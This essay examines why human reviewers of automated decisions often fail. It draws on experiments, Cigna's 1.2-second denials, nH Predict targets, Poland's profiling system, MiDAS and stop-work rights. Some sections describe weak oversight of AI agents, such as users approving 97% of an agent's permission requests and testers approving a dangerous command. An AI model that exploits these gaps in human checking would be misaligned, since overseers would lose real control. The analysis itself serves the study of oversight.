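A reviewer who distrusts a system can still adopt its bias. In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

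One group decided without AI. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The grades still affected their choices. People who decided without an AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

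Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion fits how often participants disagreed with the AI, but not the shift against women among those who used the generic AI. Disagreeing with the AI protects applicants only when its recommendation is biased, and participants often overrode it to suit their own preferences.

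The design may have contributed to this, because participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well and nothing for being fair. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single pair of applicants, since either choice can look reasonable. Finding the pattern requires comparing many decisions, which the reviewer of an individual file usually can't do.

### Evidence from people at work

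Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study oversight in real settings. Artificial tasks may make people look careless. One of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would do more checking if the stakes were high. Artificial tasks can also make people look more capable than they would be at work, because errors are far more common in the experiments. A third of the coding tasks contained a hidden defect, and half of the recommendations given to one group of doctors were wrong.

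For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed known breast cancers into the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed about 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer, they missed about 12%. The study did not involve machine errors, but it suggests that professionals doing their normal jobs also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

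The evidence on machine errors at work is more encouraging. *Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians in one study accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in only a quarter of cases. Still, about 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart or blood-thinning drugs.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault made the Allegheny County child welfare tool that Green mentions display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the families, so a wrong score could look out of place.

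Cardiologists also did well in a recent trial of AMIE, an experimental medical model from Google. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most hallucinations, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. One response included a heart scan abnormality that the scan report did not explicitly mention, which a cardiologist could check by reading the report. The 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' own assessments, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

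In all three examples, the worker had a separate source of evidence, such as the heart tracing, the family's records or the scan report, whereas an engineer who sees only an agent's summary of its own work has none.

### Do the usual remedies work?

#### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer see where the machine went wrong. The recruiters and bankers had an explanation on their screen, showing how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade. Those with the generic AI could see that it gave men a better grade for being men, but they were as likely to follow it as the others were to follow the fair AI.

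*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Showing the model's reasoning did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations occasionally make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

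Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations can help if following them is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to scrutinise the answer. A refusal that cites a sentence in the medical letter might meet the first condition, since the examiner can look it up in seconds. Three fluent paragraphs on why the claim fails would take longer to check and might only make the refusal more convincing.

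#### Training and warning signals

The doctors in Pakistan were misled despite 20 hours of training in AI. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done worse, but the result fits the older research on training that Green cites.

Knowledge of the work seems to help reviewers more than experience with AI. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An insurer might therefore gain more by assigning experienced examiners to review than by teaching new ones about AI.

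Reviewers can also be told which outputs to be suspicious of. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors with AI training, who again had six cases and three deliberately flawed recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

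This is the best direct evidence for a remedy among the recent trials, but the benefit could be quite small, and the design makes it impossible to tell which signal produced it. The trial also used errors that researchers had inserted. If ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may make it too and show a green light.

#### Planted errors

An employer can make errors less rare by mixing known ones into the reviewer's work, then tell her which of these she missed, feedback she would otherwise lack. Airports do something similar with software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

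Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that most attempts to correct the threshold of people searching for rare targets failed. Short practice periods with many targets and full feedback worked, however, and the benefit carried over when targets became rare again.

The coding study gives less certain evidence of how long such an effect lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that an annual exercise would not keep reviewers alert. Feedback may also have helped. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although by then they also had more practice.

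Planted errors also let the employer measure the hit rate, as Anthropic did when it showed its testers a dangerous command. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the recruitment experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An office that plants errors has to remove them before they affect a claimant. It also has to vary them, or examiners will learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

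#### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer can also record her own decision before seeing the system's output, then compare the two and recheck any case where they differ.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two others that made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more. This was an online experiment with a task about food, so it is weaker evidence for an insurer or a hospital than a trial with their own staff would be.

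The method also takes time, because the reviewer does the work the software was meant to save. An office could limit it to a random sample of claims or to the refusals that would do the most harm if wrong. An engineer usually can't redo all of an agent's coding herself, but she can write down what the finished program should do before she reads the code. In the billing task, she might have written one line saying that a charge and an equal refund must add to zero.

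## Time, targets and penalties in the reviewer's job

A reviewer who needs six minutes to find an error will usually miss it if she has only one. The time she has depends on staffing and workload:

seconds per case = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ cases per hour

In the running example, ten reviewers checking all 600 decisions an hour would have 60 seconds for each. Suppose a proper review takes six minutes, with five to read the file, as before, and one to record the result. The office would then need 60 reviewers. The formula leaves no time for breaks, meetings or questions to a colleague. If these take up a quarter of the day, the office needs 80.

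An average review time can also obscure how long difficult files take. If nine files in ten take two minutes each and the tenth takes 42, the average is six minutes, but a reviewer limited to six minutes per file cannot finish the tenth.

An office with too few reviewers can hire more, as a union might demand, check fewer decisions, or let everyone read faster. Faster reading costs nothing and is hard to detect from outside, since every file still carries a reviewer's name.

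### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to compare each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, to sign the denial. According to internal documents seen by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

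Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 30,000 hours at six minutes each, or two months of full-time work for about 94 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that manual review would have required hiring many more medical directors.

Most treatments on the list cost a few hundred dollars, as did properly processing a denial, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many of these claims without looking at them. Once a denial no longer required anyone to open the file, denying the claims saved money. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. It also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

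Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one patient who did appeal. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer found the test justified seven months after it was done.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That distinction is fair, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill may avoid the next test.

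#### The lawsuit

After patients sued Cigna in July 2023, the company argued that its doctors made the decisions, as the health plans required, because they submitted the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. At that stage he had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did.

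The patients also had trouble showing that the system had handled their insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial, and three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had no such letter. They offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their claims about the system. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes the same difficulty in cases against other insurers. Patients rarely have access to the records that would show who or what made a decision.

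In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The remaining claims were still going ahead in the autumn of 2026, more than three years after the first complaint. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people.

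### Targets for speed

Cigna also measured how fast its doctors handled more complicated cases, according to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). Debby Day, a medical director, reviewed requests that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. Nurses made these recommendations, but a person reviewing software's recommendations faces the same choice between accepting them and taking the time to check them.

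Day found serious mistakes. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Another recommended refusing a neck scan as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip and needed a hip scan. Correcting such mistakes took time, and Day fell behind most of her colleagues.

In early 2022, Cigna allotted four minutes to a request for approval before treatment. Each month it sent its medical directors a spreadsheet that included a score for every doctor. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, but Rucker and Armstrong could reproduce 87% of the scores with this formula:

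score = cases handled × minutes allotted per case ÷ minutes worked

A doctor who takes four minutes per case scores 100%. One who takes eight minutes finishes 60 cases in an eight-hour day and scores 50%. In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, or 84 cases a day if each is allotted four minutes. If she failed, the company could dismiss her. The score did not depend on whether her decisions were right. Day said that she and others had asked how often patients won appeals against the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

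Day took her complaint to human resources, where an employee replied that her supervisor valued her attention to detail but had to hold everyone to the metrics. Day later took leave and retired in 2022.

Cigna described Day as a disgruntled former employee and said an internal ethics process had found no wrongdoing. It said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, did not tie doctors' pay to handling times, and expected thorough and independent reviews. However, her manager wrote in a 2019 email that transaction volume, one of the figures on the spreadsheet, helped determine raises and bonuses.

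Day said that pressure to work fast led doctors to deny requests. Cigna replied that this made no sense, because approving everything would be quicker. Another former medical director disagreed with Cigna, since nurses had already written the text for a denial and the doctor only had to paste it in. The quickest decision probably depends on how the employer prepares the file, so time pressure would favour whichever decision the software has already filled in, whether refusal or approval.

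### Targets for agreement

An employer can also directly measure how closely its staff follow the software. naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, used a program named nH Predict to forecast how long older patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. Staff who strayed further from the forecast risked discipline or dismissal.

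For a patient with a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target leaves little freedom even if it applies to an average. An employee with 20 such patients could add four days in total, so one slow recovery might use up the allowance for everyone else. The forecast also couldn't reflect everything the employee might learn, for example that a patient lived alone up three flights of stairs.

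UnitedHealth said that it did not use the program to decide coverage. It said the forecast was a guide for families and care providers, and that it based its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. Both accounts could be formally correct, because a forecast with no official role in decisions can still determine most outcomes if staff lose their jobs for departing from it.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They claim that patients won more than 90% of appeals against these refusals, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let their breach of contract claims proceed and dismissed the others. That case and a similar one against the insurer Humana were ongoing in March 2025 (Swift, 2025, *Cigna can't escape US allegations of illegal AI use*).

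### AI raters' time limits

Some reviewers lose pay when they take too long. AI companies hire contractors whose staff rate and correct AI models' answers. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the non-profit TechEquity surveyed 160 such workers in the United States between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of these, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

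One worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. If he took ten minutes, he was paid for five. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, the extra five minutes would cost him $1.25. More than 60% of workers at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, which may be the most responsible choice they have.

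Other targets were hard to understand. Only 14% of workers said their employer had clearly stated what they had to achieve to remain in good standing. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. A worker who doesn't know what triggers a suspension has good reason to keep to the timer, the one target she can see.

The survey reached workers through social media and their own networks, and a union helped run it, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented. Still, detailed accounts from several contractors describe the same conflict between accuracy and pay. Google has said that it uses ratings in aggregate and that individual ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. Aggregation reduces the harm from one hurried rating, but too short a time limit affects many ratings at once.

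### What an override costs the reviewer

Even without a target for agreement, a reviewer may find it easier to agree with the software than to override it. Suppose each claims examiner must review 96 refusals in an eight-hour day, which allows five minutes for each. Agreeing takes one click, but overriding takes another ten minutes because the examiner has to write a reason and ask a supervisor to release the payment.

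When one refusal in ten is wrong, an examiner who catches every error will finish 80 files, 17% below her target. A colleague who agrees with everything will finish 96, and he can do it in a morning if he doesn't read the files. The monthly figures would show that the careful examiner was slower.

The office could fix this by counting an override as three files, since it takes three times as long. The careful examiner's 72 agreements and eight overrides would then also add up to 96. Somebody would have to reread a few overrides, or the extra credit might encourage careless ones.

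The risk of blame makes agreeing with the software even more attractive. If the examiner follows a wrong recommendation, she can say that she followed the software, but if she wrongly overrides it, the mistake is hers alone and is recorded under her name with her written reason.

#### Nurses and sepsis alerts

The Wall Street Journal described a cancer nurse at UC Davis who followed a sepsis alert she believed was wrong. It also cited a 2023 survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said that an algorithm had prompted them to do something they thought was not in the patient's best interest. Of these, 17% could override it themselves, 34% needed permission and 31% were not allowed to.

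Her doubts about such an alert would often be justified. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of a widely used sepsis model from the hospital software company Epic, covering more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Epic objected that hospitals have to adjust the model before they use it. Results would also differ at other hospitals and with newer models.

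A hospital could reasonably require a blood test after every alert, because sepsis can kill within hours and a blood test does little harm. At the rate Wong and colleagues found, staff would test about eight patients to find one with sepsis. But the hospital should call this a testing rule, and it shouldn't count the nurse as a check on the software, because she is carrying out the hospital's policy.

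### AI-written code and agents' requests

Software teams can produce code with AI much faster than they can read it. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring the work of software teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes into their products, and their review times rose by 91%. Other differences between the teams may explain part of this, but much of the work seems to have moved from writing code to checking it.

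In a survey published by Sonar in January 2026, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from such results. Still, a developer with a deadline might reasonably skip the check on a small change, particularly if her manager counts finished tasks and nobody counts the defects she prevents.

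An AI agent's requests for permission put similar pressure on the engineer who supervises it. If an agent makes 60 requests an hour and she reads each for 30 seconds, she spends half her time on them while the agent waits. Anthropic's users approved 97% of such requests, and most testers in the company's test also approved a dangerous command. Approving takes a keystroke and lets the work continue, while refusing usually means explaining what the agent should do differently.

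Users can also stop approving each action and supervise in another way. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it went wrong. The figures can't show whether they stepped in early enough, and users may have made some interruptions only to add an instruction they had forgotten.

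### Reading a low override rate

In 2014, Poland's job centres introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. A clerk entered a person's answers to a questionnaire, the software assigned a profile, and the clerk could change it. Clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation.

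This looks like rubber-stamping, but the figure alone doesn't prove it. The override rate depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on how well people check it:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs overridden

The clerks' override rate of 0.58% doesn't measure what share of the software's errors they caught. Assuming they never changed a correct profile, they caught every error if the software was wrong in 0.58% of cases, but only about one in 17 if it was wrong in 10% of cases.

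In the Polish case, other evidence makes it less likely that clerks reviewed the computer's profiling carefully. They had little time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the system in 2019.

An office can judge reviews better by rereading a random sample of files in which the reviewer agreed with the software, or by planting known errors, than by counting overrides. It can also look at review times. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, though a file that stayed open for six minutes may still have gone unread. Setting a minimum override rate would be a mistake, because reviewers who hadn't found enough errors would have to overturn correct decisions.

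Later checks of past decisions in Michigan showed how often review failed there. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. Writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, Robert Charette reported the results of a state review:

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
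| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, but people may have handled different kinds of cases, so the table doesn't prove that they caught half the errors. "Some human involvement" also doesn't mean that somebody read the whole file. Even so, almost 10,000 people were falsely accused of fraud after a staff member took part in their case.

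The agency stopped making these findings automatically in 2015 and refunded about $21 million by 2017. Claimants also sued, and in October 2022 the state announced a $20 million settlement.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest person often takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

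One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

A later case shows how blame can fall on one person even when several parties are at fault. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software failed to predict her path, and Uber had set automatic emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised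 Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez did neglect her job, so an operator can be at fault and still be a crumple zone. But Uber, which had earlier used two people per car, had given one person the dull task of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had made her the last protection against a failure of its software.

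Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the consultancy Accenture who works on Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her team seemed to spend a quarter of the day answering complaints about errors. The client wanted proof that its AI tool had introduced the errors, so the writers had to search through old versions of each text. Even when they could prove it, they were still responsible for missing the error.

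Employers can fairly hold reviewers responsible for some mistakes. An examiner who had the medical letter, enough time and the power to pay the claim should have to explain why she ignored the letter. The record of each decision needs to include what the reviewer could see and how many files she had that day, as well as her name, so that an investigator can tell a careless reviewer from one who had 30 seconds to decide.

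### Research on better oversight work

More time and fairer targets won't help much if the work is so dull that reviewers stop paying attention. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, but could choose when and how.

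The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and doubted that it achieved anything. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They rarely learned whether their comments had changed the assistant and had no contact with the students in the conversations. They also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed a problem in one chat and then the opposite problem in another.

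After two months, the researchers changed the tutors' software so that tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other and message students. Tutors also received comments on their own feedback. The researchers updated the assistant once, using the tutors' earlier suggestions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

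The tutors particularly liked the filter, which let them concentrate on more interesting conversations, and the page where they could discuss chats with each other. In questionnaires, seven of the eight felt more competent at the task than before. But they still didn't know whether most of their comments mattered. Better software could not fix that. The people running the course had to act on the comments and decide how the assistant should behave.

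The study involved only eight people, who used the new features for about three weeks, and it didn't measure whether they found more of the assistant's errors. A more enjoyable task could make oversight worse if reviewers filter out dull conversations that contain serious mistakes. An office that lets reviewers choose which conversations to review should therefore also give them a random sample.

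Faas and colleagues report that participants in the earlier grading workshops who disliked checking every answer preferred to look for mistakes the AI was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. A claims examiner could choose cases in a similar way, starting with refusals that involve handwritten letters or those just below the threshold for payment.

She would also need to know what happened to her overrides. Each week the office could tell her which ones a second reader had upheld, whether the claimants had received their money, and whether anyone had corrected the rule that caused the errors. If the same wrong refusals were still arriving a month later, she would know that whoever maintained the software was at fault, and could take them a list of cases.

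## Authority to stop a system at once

An examiner who reports wrong refusals to whoever maintains the software still has to wait for a correction while more refusals go out. With authority to stop the system, she could halt the refusals first and explain afterwards. Some factories have given their workers this power for decades. Labour law gives most workers a narrower right to stop their own work when it puts them in danger.

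### The right to refuse dangerous work

The basic rule comes from the *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981), or Convention 155, of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. A worker may leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Countries that have ratified the convention must protect the worker from "undue consequences". The worker has to report the danger to a supervisor immediately, and the employer can't order anyone back while it continues.

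The European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989) similarly protects workers who leave their posts because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. It goes further when a serious and imminent danger threatens a worker or "other persons" and the worker can't reach their immediate superior. The employer must then ensure that the worker can take appropriate steps to avoid the harm. Taking those steps must not disadvantage them unless they were careless or negligent.

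If a nurse sees an automated pump giving a patient far too much of a drug and her manager doesn't answer the phone, the directive appears to let her switch the pump off. However, a court might not count a patient among "other persons", because the directive's purpose is to protect people at work. A British appeal tribunal took a broad view in the case of a chef dismissed for refusing to cook chicken that was a health hazard. Drawing on European law, it found that he was entitled to consider his customers' health. If the nurse's manager answers and tells her to leave the pump on, this part of the directive no longer applies, and she has to rely on other rules, such as her professional duty to patients.

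American law is narrower. In July 1974 Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, maintenance workers at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio, refused to work on a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it and died 12 days earlier. The company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of their shift and later reprimanded them in writing. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation that protected their refusal.

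OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, guidance from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, lists the conditions for this protection:

- the worker genuinely believes that there is an imminent danger;
- the risk of death or serious injury is real enough to convince a reasonable person;
- the worker has asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and the employer has not done so;
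- there is too little time to deal with it through normal enforcement, such as an inspection.

Workers who refuse a task because of a hazard should stay on site until the employer orders them to leave, and they have only 30 days to complain of retaliation. The Supreme Court added that the regulation doesn't require the employer to pay for the missed work. These workers can't order the employer to fix the hazard or clear other people from the area, and they risk dismissal if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably.

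A claims examiner would not meet these conditions, because a wrongly denied claim puts her in no physical danger. Even if the law did protect her, refusing to work would stop only her own work, and the software would keep denying claims. Stopping their own work was enough for Deemer and Cornwell because they could avoid falling through the screen by staying off it.

A few American laws let workers refuse tasks that endanger other people. According to OSHA, truck drivers may refuse to drive if they reasonably fear that a defect in the vehicle could seriously injure the public, provided they first asked the employer to correct it. Railway and public transport workers may refuse to authorise the use of safety-related equipment or track that presents an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A rule like this second one would suit many overseers of AI, and could protect an engineer who refuses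 to let an agent control hospital equipment. But it would work only where the agent needs somebody's approval, and the employer could still ask another engineer to give it.

### Toyota's line-stop cord

Toyota lets assembly workers call a halt over a suspected defect, even if nobody is in danger. This protects customers, whom the right to refuse mostly leaves out. Toyota UK dates the company's use of the system to 1950 and describes a cord that runs the whole length of the production line at its Burnaston plant in England. The sequence goes like this:

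1. A worker notices a possible defect and pulls the cord, or presses a button.
2. A signboard lights up with the number of the workstation.
3. The team leader goes there and helps, while the line keeps moving.
4. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that station, production continues. If they don't, the line stops.
5. Once they have solved it, somebody pulls the cord again to restart the line.
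6. Staff look for the cause, so that the same defect doesn't come back.

The line therefore stops at what Toyota calls a fixed position, the point where each worker has completed a job, rather than at the moment of the pull. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains that this delay gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the different parts of the factory synchronized.

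Most pulls of an andon cord do not stop the line. Mark Graban, the management consultant who writes Lean Blog, visited a Toyota plant in Japan and saw workers pull the cords almost constantly while the line rarely stopped. The blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) reports an average of one team leader for every eight workers. This staffing is expensive because team leaders have to be free to come when somebody pulls the cord.

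The cord loses much of its value if team leaders aren't free to respond when workers pull it. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes an employee of Hino, a truck maker then controlled by Toyota, who wrote in 2019 that team leaders were usually filling in for absent workers and couldn't step in to help. The same article mentions a Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, that created a team leader role to answer pulls. Ford later dropped the role after comparing the plant unfavourably with a sister plant that managed without one. The Hino account is one anonymous review and the Ford story is second-hand, but both describe the temptation to reassign team leaders or cut their role because they look idle in a staffing report while waiting for a signal.

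The best-known figures on cord use also concern the Dearborn plant. Lean Blog (2026) cites a BBC story from nearly twenty years ago, which reported that workers there pulled the cord about twice a week, while workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled theirs about 2,000 times a week. The exact ratio means little because Ford's plant was new and the two plants may have counted pulls differently, but it is unlikely that Ford had a thousand times fewer problems.

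Graban's explanation is that pulling the cord puts the worker under immediate scrutiny. The worker's station number lights up, a supervisor walks over, and the worker may turn out to be wrong. If the worker lets the defect pass, somebody else finds it later and nobody traces it back to the worker. He argues that the supervisor's reaction to a mistaken pull decides whether the worker will pull the cord again. He bases this on his experience in factories, not on a controlled study, but it fits what workers in other industries report.

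### Stop-work policies

Many companies in construction, energy and other hazardous industries have stop-work policies, which let any employee halt an unsafe job. Some policies require employees to do so. At NIST, an American government research agency, staff must stop their own activity if they believe in good faith that they are in imminent danger and can't remove the danger immediately. They must also tell colleagues exposed to the same hazard.

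Workers stop unsafe work much less often than company policies allow. In 2010 the RAD Group, a consulting firm, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011) reports that 97% said their company allowed them to stop unsafe work, but they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. When they did intervene, the other person carried on about one time in five, so they would have stopped about 31 of every 100 unsafe acts they saw.

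The survey also asked people why they usually stayed silent. About a quarter said the other person would become defensive or angry, and a fifth said speaking up would make no difference. The fears of defensiveness and anger had some basis, since 27% of interventions met with defensiveness and 16% with anger. The figures are self-reported, and the RAD Group sells training in how to intervene, so it had a commercial interest in finding a lack of skill. The survey was also mostly about confronting a colleague, whereas a worker who switches off software might anger the manager who bought it.

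#### Stopping as an ordinary part of the job

In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) found that stopping work depends on procedures, technology and support from other people as well as on the individual's willingness. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, by Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), the lead researcher rode along with six repair crews during a three-month study of a water utility.

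The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They found this easy when they could treat it as the best way to get the job done, and didn't think of it as a safety decision. Written procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely led them to stop. If one crew couldn't comply with a procedure at a site, the next crew probably couldn't either. Havinga and colleagues suggest giving workers other ways to complete the job, which the workers can arrange themselves.

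The suggestion applies well to a claims office, although six crews at one utility can't represent every workplace and a leaking pipe is different from a faulty program. An examiner will hesitate to stop the software if that means nobody gets paid. If she can instead send refusals to a manual queue while payments continue, she is only choosing a slower method for some of the work.

Havinga and colleagues also point out that stop-work policies can oblige workers to stop and can give employers a way to hold them accountable after an accident. A policy can therefore make workers responsible for a danger without giving them a practical way to deal with it, much as reviewers can be blamed for errors they had no time to find.

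### The price of a mistaken stop

A worker who has to decide quickly will sometimes be wrong. How certain she should be before stopping a system depends on the costs:

minimum probability of a fault = cost of stopping ÷ harm that stopping would prevent

Suppose holding refusals for an hour costs the claims office $200 in extra work, and a serious fault would do $20,000 of harm before the next audit found it. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault is more than 1%. At 1%, 99 stops out of 100 would be unnecessary, and the office would still break even. If the examiner could stop the system only by shutting down the whole office, at a cost of $10,000, they would need to be at least 50% sure there was a serious fault.

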